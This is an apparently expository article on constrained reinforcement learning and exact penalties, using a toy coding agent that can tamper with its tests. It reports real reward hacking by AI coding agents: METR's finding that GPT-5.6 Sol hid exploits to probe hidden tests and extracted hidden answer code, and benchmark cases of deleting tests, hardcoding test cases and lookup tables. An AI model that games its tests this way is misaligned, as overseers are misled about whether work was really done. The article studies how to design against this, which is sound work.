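# Exact penalties for constrained reward maximisation, and what they imply for reward hacking

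## Reward, constraints and the problem that penalties are meant to solve

Reinforcement learning trains a machine, called the agent, by scoring the results of its actions. Each score is a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that high rewards become more frequent. Designers usually care about more than the reward. A warehouse robot should move boxes quickly without hitting people, and a coding agent should make the tests pass without rewriting them.

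A designer can add a rule to a reward-maximising agent's task in two ways. A constraint excludes every way of acting that breaks the rule, while a penalty allows them but subtracts from the reward when the agent breaks it. A penalty is exact if, at some finite size, the best behaviour under the penalty is the same as under the constraint. The difference between constraints and penalties matters for reward hacking, in which an agent earns high reward in a way that its designers did not intend and would not accept.

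### Policies, rewards and costs

The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, written π. In each situation a policy gives every available action a probability, so a policy can be partly random. The standard model of an agent that acts over many steps is the Markov decision process, which Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, build from these parts:

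- a set of states s, the situations the agent can be in, with a distribution over starting states;
- a set of actions a;
- transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state from the current state and action alone;
- a reward r(s, a) for each step;
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, which shrinks the weight of later rewards.

For a coding agent, the state is the repository together with everything the agent has read and done so far, and an action is its next command or edit. The expected reward of a policy is the average, over all the ways an episode can unfold, of the discounted total:

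J_r(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

With γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives 100 steps from now has a weight of about 0.37.

A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost and a budget. The cost c(s, a) is a separate signal that counts violations, for instance 1 when an action breaks the rule and 0 when it does not. The expected cost J_c(π) is its discounted average total, computed in the same way as expected reward. The budget d is the amount of expected cost that the designer allows. A policy is feasible if J_c(π) ≤ d, and the constrained problem is to find the feasible policy with the highest expected reward:

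maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

Penalties are popular mostly because they change only the reward and need no new training method. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that when reward and cost share a discount factor, the value of a weighted sum of the two is the weighted sum of their values. If a designer replaces r with r − λc, where λ is a fixed penalty per unit of cost, the result is an ordinary reward, which any reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise.

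### Never, on average, or in every episode

"The agent must respect the limit" can mean several things, and the literature does not always distinguish them. Wachi and colleagues list seven formulations. Three matter most here: the agent never violates the rule, violates it at most d times on average, or violates it at most d times in any episode.

Suppose an agent works through projects of twenty tasks each. The cost is the number of tasks on which it tampers with the tests, and d = 1, without discounting. One policy tampers on exactly one task in every project. Another tampers on all twenty tasks in one project out of twenty, picked at random, and works honestly on the rest. Both average one violation per project.

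| Requirement | Formal condition | Tampers once in every project | Tampers twenty times in one project out of twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never violate | cost is 0 at every step, with probability 1 | broken | broken |
| At most d on average | J_c(π) ≤ d | met | met |
| At most d in every episode | total cost ≤ d, with probability 1 | met | broken |

The constrained problem above limits the average cost. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the condition J_c ≤ d does not guarantee that every realised trajectory has cost at most d. Expected cost can't be observed directly, so the experiments in that paper estimate it from a finite number of test episodes. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) uses the name "episodic constraint" for a limit on the cost of the whole trajectory, but its formula limits only the expected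 cost, so the second policy in the table satisfies it. The same paper recommends this kind of limit for things like total energy consumption, and a limit at every step for avoiding accidents. That seems right, because energy saved in one episode can make up for energy wasted in another, while a collision can't be offset in this way.

Another variant limits the probability of any violation. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how to obtain this limit from one on expected cost. Over T + 1 steps, each unsafe state has a cost of 1 − δ/(T + 1) and each safe state a cost of −δ/(T + 1), where δ is the tolerated probability. Without discounting, the total cost is the number of unsafe states minus δ, so if the expected total is at most 0, the expected number of unsafe states is at most δ. The chance of at least one unsafe state cannot exceed that expected number, so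 it is also at most δ. However, a policy can meet the probability limit without meeting the limit on expected cost. For example, the second policy in the table has a 5% chance of any violation, but its expected number of violations is 1.

When the budget is zero (d = 0) and costs are never negative, the three requirements in the table are equivalent. The expected total cost can then be zero only if the total is zero with probability 1, so a constraint on expected cost already rules out violations. This need not hold if costs can be negative. The construction in the previous paragraph also has a limit of zero, but its safe states have negative costs, and it allows violations with probability δ.

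*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) uses the zero-tolerance form for control systems that must never enter a set of failure states. In its discrete-time version, a trajectory that fails at step t has a discounted risk of γ^t, which is positive however late the failure comes, so a controller is safe exactly when its risk is zero. The paper also explains why checking each step for failure is not enough. Some states are not failures themselves, but every path from them ends in failure, as when a car is too close to a wall to brake in time. An agent that must never fail has to avoid those states as well.

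Average budgets above zero can also break *Bellman's principle of optimality*, the rule that the remainder of an optimal plan is itself optimal from whatever state the agent has reached. Most reinforcement learning algorithms rely on this principle. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) reports that constraints on expected frequencies can produce a unique optimal policy that violates it, whereas constraints on each sample path do not. The table suggests why, since whether twenty tamperings in this project are acceptable depends on how the agent behaves in the other nineteen projects, and the current state does not contain that information.

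### Reward hacking, and when a rule can forbid it

Developers of coding agents rely heavily on rewards that a program can check. In the usual set-up, described in *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026), the environment supplies a repository snapshot, a bug description and a hidden test suite, and the task counts as solved if the tests pass. The tests only approximate the real objective, a correct fix. Known ways to exploit this gap include deleting or modifying tests, writing special cases for the test inputs, and exiting early with a success status.

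In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks. METR (2026) counted behaviour as cheating if it improved the score by exploiting bugs in the environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. In one task, the model hid exploits in intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software.

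METR reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in the time a skilled human would need) that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when cheating was scored as failure and more than 270 hours when it was scored as success. METR considers neither figure robust. This was an evaluation and not a training run, so it does not show how the model learned to cheat. Gui holds that models learn this kind of shortcut in training environments that leak the answer. That is plausible, but it remains an inference because Gui's experiments were on finished models.

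METR could compute both numbers only because it had some way of deciding which attempts were cheating. Constraints and penalties also require a way to detect violations. To write "do not hack" as J_c(π) ≤ d, the designer needs a cost c that a monitor (any classifier, test or judge that flags violations) can compute during training.

For some hacks, the signal is easy to find. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), a benchmark of programming problems on which cheating is easy, tested three signals: whether the agent had edited or deleted the test files, whether its solution passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, and how a language model classified the solution after reading it. Each signal defines a slightly different violation. For example, Google's Gemini CLI deleted the test script in six cases where its solution was correct, apparently as routine cleanup. If every change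 to the test files counted as a violation, those six cases would count too.

Other hacks are hard to count. Gabor and colleagues placed 20.7% of the solutions that Anthropic's Claude Code wrote for 145 well-specified problems in a grey area, because they were heuristics that handle many of the test cases but do not solve the problem in general. They did not call these reward hacking, since a partial solution may be an honest best effort. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark of larger programming projects, documents agents that store the visible tests in a lookup table, which a reader of the code can spot. It also documents agents that build each feature separately, so that the features pass their own tests but do not share state. In that last case it is hard to say where careless engineering ends and a violation begins, and a designer needs to know that to write the cost function.

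### A coding agent that can tamper with its tests

The rest of the argument uses one simple example. A coding agent earns a reward of 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. Honest work passes 40% of the time, while tampering with the tests always makes them pass. Each task is a separate episode with a single choice, so discounting doesn't matter, and a single number x describes the policy: the share of tasks on which the agent tampers. The cost is 1 for a task with tampering and 0 for any other. The example assumes for now that the monitor catches every case, but real monitors miss some, which changes the calculations.

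The agent works honestly on a share 1 − x of the tasks and passes 40% of those, and it passes all of the rest. Expected reward and expected cost are therefore

J_r = 0.4(1 − x) + 1·x = 0.4 + 0.6x

J_c = x

| Share of tasks with tampering (x) | Expected reward | Expected cost | Tasks passed by honest work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 40% |
| 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.05 | 38% |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.5 | 20% |
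| 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 0% |

Expected reward rises with x, so without a constraint the optimum is x = 1, where the agent tampers on every task, has a perfect measured pass rate and solves none of the tasks honestly. With a budget d between 0 and 1, the feasible policies are those with x ≤ d, and the best is x = d. A zero-tolerance constraint (d = 0) gives x = 0 and an expected reward of 0.4. Compared with the unconstrained optimum, the designer gives up 0.6 of measured reward, all of which came from tampering.

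The 0.6 is the gain from tampering on one task. It equals 1 minus the honest pass rate, so it is larger on harder tasks. The limited evidence fits this. Gui found that attempts to recover the answer were rare on easy problems and concentrated on the hardest. In *EvilGenie*, nine problems had tests that rejected some valid answers, which made honest success unlikely. OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI hardcoded test cases on four, three and two of those nine respectively, compared with 2.1% or less of the 145 well-specified problems. Nine problems is a very small sample, but the gap is wide.

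A designer could write "do not tamper" as a linear penalty or a hinge penalty. A linear penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for every tampered task. A hinge penalty applies only to the amount by which expected cost exceeds the budget. When the budget is zero, the two are the same, because all tampering is excess. With a budget of 0.05, an agent that tampers on 3% of tasks is penalised under the linear penalty but not under the hinge.

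The size of the penalty also matters. A linear penalty of 0.1 turns the agent's objective into 0.4 + 0.6x − 0.1x = 0.4 + 0.5x, and the best policy is still to tamper on every task. A better value is hard to guess. Tessler and colleagues trained simulated robots to move while keeping average motor torque below 25%, and they tried the same fixed penalty weights on each. A weight of 0.1 reduced a humanoid robot's torque only from 28.6% to 28.5%. The same weight cut a cheetah-like robot's torque from 37.8% to 13.9%, but the robot stopped doing its task and its reward fell from 2,989.5 to −0.4. Massiani and colleagues observe that practitioners still commonly penalise failure and choose the size of the penalty heuristically.

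### Where the ideas come from

Penalties entered optimisation through mechanics. In *Variational Methods for the Solution of Problems of Equilibrium and Vibrations*, an address given in May 1941 and printed in 1943, Courant considered a membrane whose edge is free to move, but whose movement adds energy proportional to a weight times the squared displacement. As the weight grows without bound, the free edge becomes a clamped one. At any finite weight the edge can still move a little, so this penalty reproduces the constraint only in the limit. Penalties that work at a finite weight came in the 1960s. Burke (1991), in *An Exact Penalization Viewpoint of Constrained Optimization*, credits the idea to Eremin in 1966 and Zangwill in 1967, with a forerunner in the "big-M" method of linear programming, which he traces to a book of 1953. Zangwill (1967), in *Non-Linear Programming Via Penalty Functions*,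 showed that concave constrained problems reduce to a single unconstrained maximisation, or at most to a finite sequence of them. Derman and Veinott (1972) studied constrained decision processes in *Constrained Markov decision chains*, 27 years before the 1999 work by Altman that is usually cited for them.

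## The Lagrangian: a price for each unit of violation

In the coding example, a linear penalty of 0.1 per tampered task was too small to change the agent's behaviour. The eighteenth-century method of Lagrange multipliers replaces the limit on violations with a penalty for each unit of violation, and lets a designer calculate the size of that penalty instead of guessing it.

Suppose the budget is now d = 0.1, so the agent may tamper on at most 10% of tasks. The best feasible policy is x = 0.1, and its expected reward is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46.

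### From a limit to a price

For a policy π and a number λ ≥ 0, the Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

The Lagrangian L subtracts λ from a policy's reward for each unit by which the policy exceeds the budget, and adds λ for each unit of the budget it leaves unused. The term λd is the same for every policy, so the policies that maximise L are exactly those that maximise J_r − λJ_c, the objective under a linear penalty.

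Let g(λ) be the highest value of L that any policy reaches at a given λ. This function, the dual function, is never lower than the constrained optimum. The best feasible policy has J_c ≤ d, so its Lagrangian is at least as large as its reward, and g(λ) is at least as large as that. Every λ therefore gives an upper bound on what the constrained agent can earn. The dual problem is to find the lowest of these bounds:

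minimise g(λ) over λ ≥ 0

The solution is the Lagrange multiplier λ*. The search is over a single number and has no false minima, because L is a straight line in λ for each fixed policy, and the maximum of a set of straight lines is convex.

For the coding agent,

L = 0.4 + 0.6x − λ(x − 0.1) = 0.4 + 0.1λ + (0.6 − λ)x

This is a straight line in x, so the maximum lies at one end. When λ is below 0.6, the maximum is at x = 1 and g(λ) = 1 − 0.9λ. When λ is above 0.6, it is at x = 0 and g(λ) = 0.4 + 0.1λ. The dual function falls until λ = 0.6 and rises afterwards, so λ* = 0.6 and the lowest bound is 0.46. This equals the constrained optimum, so the duality gap, which is the difference between the two, is zero.

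### Occupancy measures and the zero duality gap

The gap is less obviously zero for agents that act over many steps, because expected reward can be a nonlinear function of the action probabilities. Suppose that to tamper, an agent has to unlock the test file and then edit it. One policy always does both. Another never unlocks the file, and wouldn't edit it if it found it unlocked. Averaging their action probabilities gives a policy that unlocks the file half the time and, once it is unlocked, edits it half the time. This policy tampers in a quarter of episodes, whereas the average of the two original policies' tampering rates is a half. The duality gap can be positive in optimisation problems with this kind of nonlinearity.

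The difficulty disappears when a policy is described by where it goes instead of by its action probabilities. The occupancy measure ν(s, a) is the discounted share of time that the agent spends in state s taking action a:

ν(s, a) = (1 − γ) [ Pr(s₀ = s, a₀ = a) + γ Pr(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) + γ² Pr(s₂ = s, a₂ = a) + … ]

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. Expected reward and expected cost are then plain weighted sums:

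(1 − γ) J_r(π) = Σ ν(s, a) r(s, a)

(1 − γ) J_c(π) = Σ ν(s, a) c(s, a)

Not every table of shares is possible, since an agent can only be in a state if it started there or arrived from somewhere else. With μ(s) for the probability of starting in s, each state must satisfy a balance equation:

Σₐ ν(s, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ ν(s′, a′) Pr(s | s′, a′)

where the last sum runs over all states s′ and actions a′. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, explains that any non-negative ν satisfying these equations is the occupancy measure of some policy. To recover the policy, divide each share by the total for its state: π(a | s) = ν(s, a) / Σₐ ν(s, a). This policy looks only at the current state, so an agent with an average budget gains nothing from remembering its history.

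In the unlocking example, averaging the two occupancy measures gives a different result from averaging the action probabilities. The policy that never unlocks the file spends no time in the unlocked state, so it doesn't affect what the recovered policy does there. The recovered policy unlocks the file half the time and then always edits it, so it tampers in exactly half the episodes.

When there are finitely many states and actions, the constrained problem is therefore to choose non-negative numbers ν(s, a) that maximise a weighted sum, subject to one linear equation per state and one linear inequality for the budget. This is a linear programme, and a linear programme with an optimal solution has no duality gap. Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2023) call this equivalence well known and credit it to Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). The equivalence requires reward and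 cost to share a discount factor. When the discount factors differ, the problem can be NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every instance. Szepesvári cites a theorem by Feinberg (2000) showing that this is true even of deciding whether a feasible policy exists, given m states and 2m − 1 constraints that each have their own discount factor.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove a version for continuous states and actions, such as a robot's positions and motor commands. Their theorem has two main conditions:

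- the reward and the constraint signals are bounded;
- some policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare, which for a single budget means J_c(π) < d. This is Slater's condition.

The proof uses the function P(d), the best expected reward achievable with budget d. If we mix the occupancy measures of the best policies for two different budgets in equal parts, some policy has the mixed measure, and its reward and cost are the averages of the two originals. So the best reward at the average budget is at least the average of the two best rewards. The same holds for unequal mixtures, so P is concave. By a standard result, concavity and Slater's condition together imply that there is no gap. Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, had also shown that there is no gap for problems with countably many states, under suitable conditions.

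In the theorem, the policy can be any rule, but real agents use neural networks with a limited number of parameters. Paternain and colleagues extend the theorem to networks that can approximate any policy to within ε, where ε bounds the total difference in action probabilities in each state. The occupancy measures then differ by at most ε/(1 − γ). This bound is weak for long tasks. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, it equals 1, which is half the largest possible difference of 2. The extended result also guarantees only that good parameters exist, and training may fail to find them.

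### The multiplier as a price

With a zero gap, g(λ*) equals P(d). Since no policy has a Lagrangian above g(λ*), every policy π satisfies

J_r(π) ≤ P(d) + λ*(J_c(π) − d)

Applying the inequality to the best policy for another budget d′ gives P(d′) ≤ P(d) + λ*(d′ − d). A line with slope λ* therefore touches the curve P at d and lies on or above it everywhere else, so λ* is the rate at which the best achievable reward rises as the designer loosens the budget. For the coding agent, moving the budget from 0.10 to 0.11 raises the best reward from 0.460 to 0.466, which is 0.6 per unit. If the best policy leaves part of the budget unused, loosening the budget does not raise the best reward, and λ* = 0.

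The price usually depends on the budget. Suppose that half the tasks are hard, with an honest pass rate of 10%, and half are easy, with an honest pass rate of 70%. The average is still 40%, but tampering now gains 0.9 on a hard task and 0.3 on an easy one. An agent with a limited budget tampers on hard tasks first.

| Budget (d) | Best policy | Best expected reward | λ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | tampers on 20% of hard tasks | 0.49 | 0.9 |
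| 0.5 | tampers on all hard tasks and no easy ones | 0.85 | anything from 0.3 to 0.9 |
| 0.7 | tampers on all hard tasks and 40% of easy ones | 0.91 | 0.3 |

The curve has a kink at d = 0.5. Loosening the budget there would raise the reward by 0.3 per unit, and tightening it would lower the reward by 0.9 per unit, so any value between 0.3 and 0.9 is a valid Lagrange multiplier.

The same inequality gives an upper limit on the price. Let π₀ be any policy that stays strictly below the budget. Rearranging gives

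λ* ≤ (P(d) − J_r(π₀)) / (d − J_c(π₀))

The numerator is how much less reward π₀ earns than the constrained optimum, and the denominator is its slack, the unused part of the budget. In the original example with d = 0.1, the honest policy x = 0 earns 0.06 less than the optimum and has a slack of 0.1, so the limit is 0.06/0.1 = 0.6, which is exactly λ*.

The limit can be looser than this. With mixed tasks and d = 0.7, the honest policy gives (0.91 − 0.40)/0.7 ≈ 0.73, more than twice the true price of 0.3. A policy that tampers on all hard tasks and no easy ones gives (0.91 − 0.85)/0.2 = 0.3, which is exact.

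A designer also doesn't know P(d) before solving the problem, but can use any upper bound on reward in its place. No coding agent passes more than 100% of its tasks, so in the original example the honest policy alone gives the bound λ* ≤ (1 − 0.4)/0.1 = 6. This bound is safe but ten times too high, and a linear penalty of 6 would eliminate tampering altogether, even though the budget allows 0.1.

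### Why a fixed price does not select a 10% budget

It is tempting to conclude that a designer who knows λ* can put it into the reward as a linear penalty and get the constrained optimum. In the coding example this fails at every value of λ:

| Linear penalty (λ) | Penalised reward | Best share of tampering (x) | Expected reward before the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.4 + 0.3x | 1 | 1.00 |
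| 0.59 | 0.4 + 0.01x | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | any value from 0 to 1 | 0.40 to 1.00 |
| 0.61 | 0.4 − 0.01x | 0 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.4 − 0.4x | 0 | 0.40 |

The agent tampers on everything when the penalty is below 0.6 and never tampers when it is above 0.6. At exactly 0.6, the penalty cancels the gain from tampering, so the agent has no reason to prefer 10% to any other share. The budget d does not appear in the penalised reward, and λ* is 0.6 for every budget strictly between 0 and 1, so the agent faces the same penalised reward at λ* whether the designer wanted 10% or 90%.

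Massiani and colleagues give an example with the same structure. An agent in a safe state can stay there for no reward or enter a failure state for a reward of 1. The discount factor is 0.1, and the discounted risk of failure may be at most 0.01. In the paper's calculation the agent chooses once and enters the failure state with probability θ. Its discounted reward and its discounted risk both equal 0.1θ, so the constrained optimum is θ = 0.1. The penalty p comes one step later than the reward, which means that it shrinks by another factor of 0.1, and the penalised objective is

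0.1θ(1 − 0.1p)

Below p = 10 the best policy always fails, above p = 10 it never fails, and at p = 10 every θ has the same value. Raising the risk limit to 0.05 would move the constrained optimum to θ = 0.5 but leave the critical penalty at 10. Massiani and colleagues conclude that penalties alone are poorly suited to tasks that tolerate some risk.

This does not contradict the zero duality gap, because the gap compares optimal values, whereas the designer wants a policy. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) show in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that every optimal policy for the constrained problem maximises the Lagrangian at λ*, but other policies can maximise it too.

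Their example is a monitoring task with a base and two sites. The agent must go from the base to one of the sites, and from a site it can stay or return to the base. It has to spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much of the rest as possible at the base. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability solves the task, since the agent then spends a third of its time in each place.

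We can replace the two requirements with fixed bonuses for time at each site, where time at the base is worth 1. If both bonuses are below 1, the agent spends half its time at the base, so the sites can't each get a third of its time. If one bonus is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent goes to that site and stays there. The desired policy is optimal only when both bonuses equal 1, and then every other policy is optimal too.

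Szepesvári calls the belief that the right multipliers solve the problem the "scalarization fallacy", and compares it to a mistake about rock-paper-scissors. If one player picks each move with probability 1/3, the opponent expects the same result from any strategy. The opponent should still play all three moves equally often, because the first player could adapt and exploit any other strategy. Similarly, a multiplier that adjusts to the agent's behaviour would penalise it for exceeding the budget, while a fixed one leaves the agent indifferent between exceeding the budget and staying within it. Methods that adjust λ during training use this.

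### Why constrained optima are often random

The failure is closely connected with randomness. An ordinary decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy, meaning one that always picks the same action in a given state. A linear penalty produces an ordinary decision process, so at every λ some deterministic policy is optimal. If only random policies solve the constrained problem, they must tie in the penalised problem with a deterministic policy that does not solve the constrained one.

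Optimal policies under a constraint are often random because deterministic policies tend to use too much or too little of the budget. In the coding example, the only deterministic choices are x = 0 and x = 1. With d = 0.1, x = 1 is not allowed and x = 0 earns 0.40. Mixing the two uses exactly the whole budget and earns 0.46.

With one budget, some optimal policy randomises in at most one state. This follows from the linear programme, which always has an optimal solution at a corner of the feasible region. At a corner, the number of positive variables is no larger than the number of constraints (leaving aside the requirement that variables be non-negative). The programme has one balance equation for each state, plus one budget constraint, so the number of positive shares ν(s, a) exceeds the number of visited states by at most one. Each visited state needs at least one action, so at most one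 state can have a second. With n budgets, the policy randomises in at most n states, a result that Szepesvári takes from Altman's book. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996) proves a similar bound for countably infinite state spaces. The mixed-task table fits this pattern, with the agent randomising only on hard tasks at d = 0.1 and only on easy ones at d = 0.7.

The right amount of randomness also depends on how often each situation comes up. Szepesvári's example has two states, left and right. On the left, the agent can stay and earn nothing, or move right, which earns 1 unit of reward and loses 1 unit of a second signal. On the right, it earns 1 unit of both. The second signal must average at least zero, and only the first step counts. If the agent starts on the left in 60% of episodes, it has to stay there with probability 1/3. If it starts there in 75% of episodes, the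 probability rises to 2/3, because fewer episodes start on the right to offset the losses. In the coding example, if only a quarter of the tasks were hard, a budget of 0.1 would allow tampering on 40% of them instead of 20%. Changing the mix of training tasks would therefore change the optimal behaviour even on tasks that stayed the same.

One response is to allow only deterministic policies. Szepesvári mentions accountability and reproducibility as reasons, for example in autonomous driving. But the loss in reward can be as large as the difference between the best and the worst policy, and deciding whether any deterministic policy meets the constraints is NP-hard.

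A fixed penalty works in some cases. With mixed tasks and a budget of d = 0.5, any λ strictly between 0.3 and 0.9 makes tampering worthwhile on hard tasks but not on easy ones, so the constrained optimum is the only solution to the penalised problem. This works because a deterministic policy happens to use up this budget exactly.

Something similar happens when task difficulty varies smoothly. If honest pass rates were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and the agent knew the rate for each task, a penalty of 0.9 would let it gain from tampering only on tasks with an honest pass rate below 10%. These make up 10% of all tasks, which matches the budget. An error of 0.05 in the penalty would then change the share of tasks the agent tampers with by 5 percentage points, instead of switching it between tampering on every task and on none. Training tasks for real agents vary in difficulty, so the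 coding example probably exaggerates how abruptly behaviour changes with the penalty. But a designer would still need to know how the gains from tampering are distributed to arrive at 0.9.

### A budget of zero

If the designer allows no tampering at all, the problem of choosing between x = 0.1 and other mixtures disappears. With d = 0 the Lagrangian is 0.4 + (0.6 − λ)x, so any λ above 0.6 makes the constrained optimum, x = 0, the only optimum. The dual function equals 0.4 for every λ from 0.6 upwards, so there is no largest optimal multiplier. A designer who sets the penalty at 6 instead of 0.6 loses no reward here, but would lose 0.06 with a budget of 0.1.

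When the budget is zero, Slater's condition fails because no policy can have a cost below zero. The bound on λ* that relies on a strictly feasible policy therefore doesn't apply. A finite λ* still exists if there are finitely many states and actions, because the problem is then a linear programme, and linear programmes don't need Slater's condition. At any price above λ*, every policy with a positive cost does strictly worse than the best policy with zero cost.

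Massiani and colleagues explain the difference between zero and positive budgets by which actions remain available. A zero budget forbids failure on every path, so it removes the actions after which failure is unavoidable. This leaves an ordinary decision process with fewer actions, which has a deterministic optimum that doesn't depend on where the agent starts. An average budget of 10%, by contrast, removes no action from any state.

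### Can one reward express every goal?

These results bear on Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal or purpose can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Szepesvári argues that constrained problems are genuinely different from ordinary ones and that the hypothesis looks limiting for problems with constraints on values.

In the coding example, no reward that depends only on the current task and action, including r − λc, can make the policy x = 0.1 better than both x = 0 and x = 1. The expected reward of x = 0.1 is 0.9 times that of x = 0 plus 0.1 times that of x = 1, and a weighted average of two numbers can't be larger than both. So x = 0.1 can be optimal only if x = 0 and x = 1 are optimal too. In the constrained problem, however, x = 0.1 is strictly better than both, because x = 0 earns less and x = 1 breaks the rule. The same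 argument covers any constrained problem whose only optimal policies are random.

*Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows that stationary rewards, which depend only on the state and action and do not change over time, cannot express goals that are convex functions of how often the agent visits each state and takes each action. This larger class of goals includes constrained decision processes.

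Both results restrict what the reward may depend on. By Szepesvári's theorem, constrained problems cannot be rewritten as ordinary ones *with the same states and actions*. Adding information to the state gives the designer more options. Suppose the coding agent works through batches of ten tasks and its state includes the number of tasks it has tampered with so far in the batch. The reward is 1 for each pass, minus 1 for every tampered task after the first. The first tampering gains 0.6 and each further one loses 0.4, so the best policy tampers exactly once per batch, which is 10% of tasks. This single reward produces the desired share, but the rule is stricter because the limit holds in every batch, not only on average. If some tasks were harder than others, the agent could no longer offset extra tampering in a batch with three hard tasks by tampering less in a batch with none. Calvo-Fullana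 and colleagues also enlarge the state, by adding the multipliers and letting them change while the agent runs.

The disagreement is therefore partly about what counts as a reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues set out to specify the conditions goals must meet for the hypothesis to be true, instead of accepting or rejecting it outright. Szepesvári still sees value in methods for a single reward, because an algorithm can use them inside a loop that keeps adjusting the weights.

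The hypothesis holds up well for a developer who wants an agent never to tamper with its tests. With finitely many states and actions and a monitor that detects all tampering, a single reward with a large enough linear penalty has the same optimal policies as the constrained problem. If the developer instead tolerates an average tampering rate of 10%, a fixed linear penalty generally isn't enough. A hinge penalty avoids the tie by penalising only the amount by which the average rate exceeds 10%, but the objective is then no longer an expected sum of rewards.

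## Exact penalties: when a finite weight is enough

With a budget of 0.1, a linear penalty failed in the coding example because it charged the agent for all tampering, including the share that the budget allows. A hinge penalty charges only for the excess. For a policy π, let v(π) be the amount by which its expected cost exceeds the budget:

v(π) = max(0, J_c(π) − d)

Under a hinge penalty of weight κ, the agent maximises

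H(π) = J_r(π) − κ v(π)

With d = 0.1, a coding agent that tampers on 15% of tasks pays 0.05κ.

### The theorem and its proof

The proof starts from an inequality derived earlier for the Lagrange multiplier λ*, the rate at which the best achievable reward P(d) rises as the designer loosens the budget. If the constrained problem has a multiplier, every policy satisfies

J_r(π) ≤ P(d) + λ*(J_c(π) − d)

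The difference J_c(π) − d is never larger than v(π), and λ* is never negative, so the inequality still holds with v(π) in place of the difference. Subtracting κ v(π) from both sides gives

H(π) ≤ P(d) − (κ − λ*) v(π)

Now let κ be larger than λ*. A policy that exceeds the budget has a positive v, so its penalised value is strictly below P(d). A policy within the budget incurs no penalty, so its penalised value is its reward, which equals P(d) only if the policy solves the constrained problem. The policies that maximise H are therefore exactly the solutions of the constrained problem, so the penalty is exact. In the coding example, every κ above 0.6 gives x = 0.1.

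Truemper (1975), in *Note on Finite Convergence of Exterior Penalty Functions*, showed that a finite weight works whenever the Lagrangian has a saddle point. A saddle point is a policy and a multiplier that together close the duality gap, which the proof above assumes. The older literature calls the hinge a "linear exterior penalty", which is different from the linear penalty in the coding example.

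A designer can use the theorem without knowing λ*. If the best policy under some hinge weight meets the budget, it solves the constrained problem whatever the weight, because the penalty is zero for every feasible policy and so none of them can earn more reward. The designer can therefore start with a guess and keep multiplying it by ten until the resulting policy meets the budget. In the example, κ = 0.1 gives x = 1 and κ = 1 gives x = 0.1. The search ends after finitely many steps because λ* is finite. This is one way to see why Zangwill needed at most a finite sequence of unconstrained problems in the concave case.

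Training rarely finds the exact optimum, and the same inequality covers policies that fall slightly short of it. If the penalised value of a policy is within ε of P(d), then

v(π) ≤ ε / (κ − λ*)

*Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (Wolf, Fatkhullin and He, 2026) states this bound for the expected violation and takes the underlying inequality from a textbook by Nesterov. The bound is a reason for designers to set κ some margin above λ*. If training stops within 0.01 of the optimum in the coding example, the excess is at most 0.025 with κ = 1 and at most 0.002 with κ = 6. With κ = 0.61, the bound is 1, which rules nothing out. Even an agent that tampers on every task is then only 0.009 below the optimum, which is within the 0.01 tolerance.

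### Several constraints, and why equality is not enough

With several constraints, each has its own multiplier and excess. If the designer multiplies the sum of the excesses by one weight κ, the same proof works when κ is larger than the largest multiplier. Suppose the coding agent must also limit how often it copies code without a licence, and the multipliers are 0.6 for tampering and 0.2 for copying. Any κ above 0.6 is enough. If the designer gave each constraint its own weight, copying would need only a weight above 0.2.

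The threshold depends on how the penalty combines the violations. If it penalises only the largest excess, an agent that has exceeded one budget can exceed the other by the same amount without adding to the penalty. Exceeding both gains 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 per unit of excess, so κ must be above the sum of the multipliers. *Exact Penalty Functions in Nonlinear Programming* (Han and Mangasarian, 1979) gives the general result, in which the lower bound on the weight is a norm of the multipliers, such as their largest entry or their sum.

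In each case the weight must be strictly larger than the threshold. At κ = 0.6 in the coding example, the penalty cancels the gain from each tampered task beyond the budget, and H equals 0.46 for every x from 0.1 to 1, so tampering on every task scores as well as the constrained optimum.

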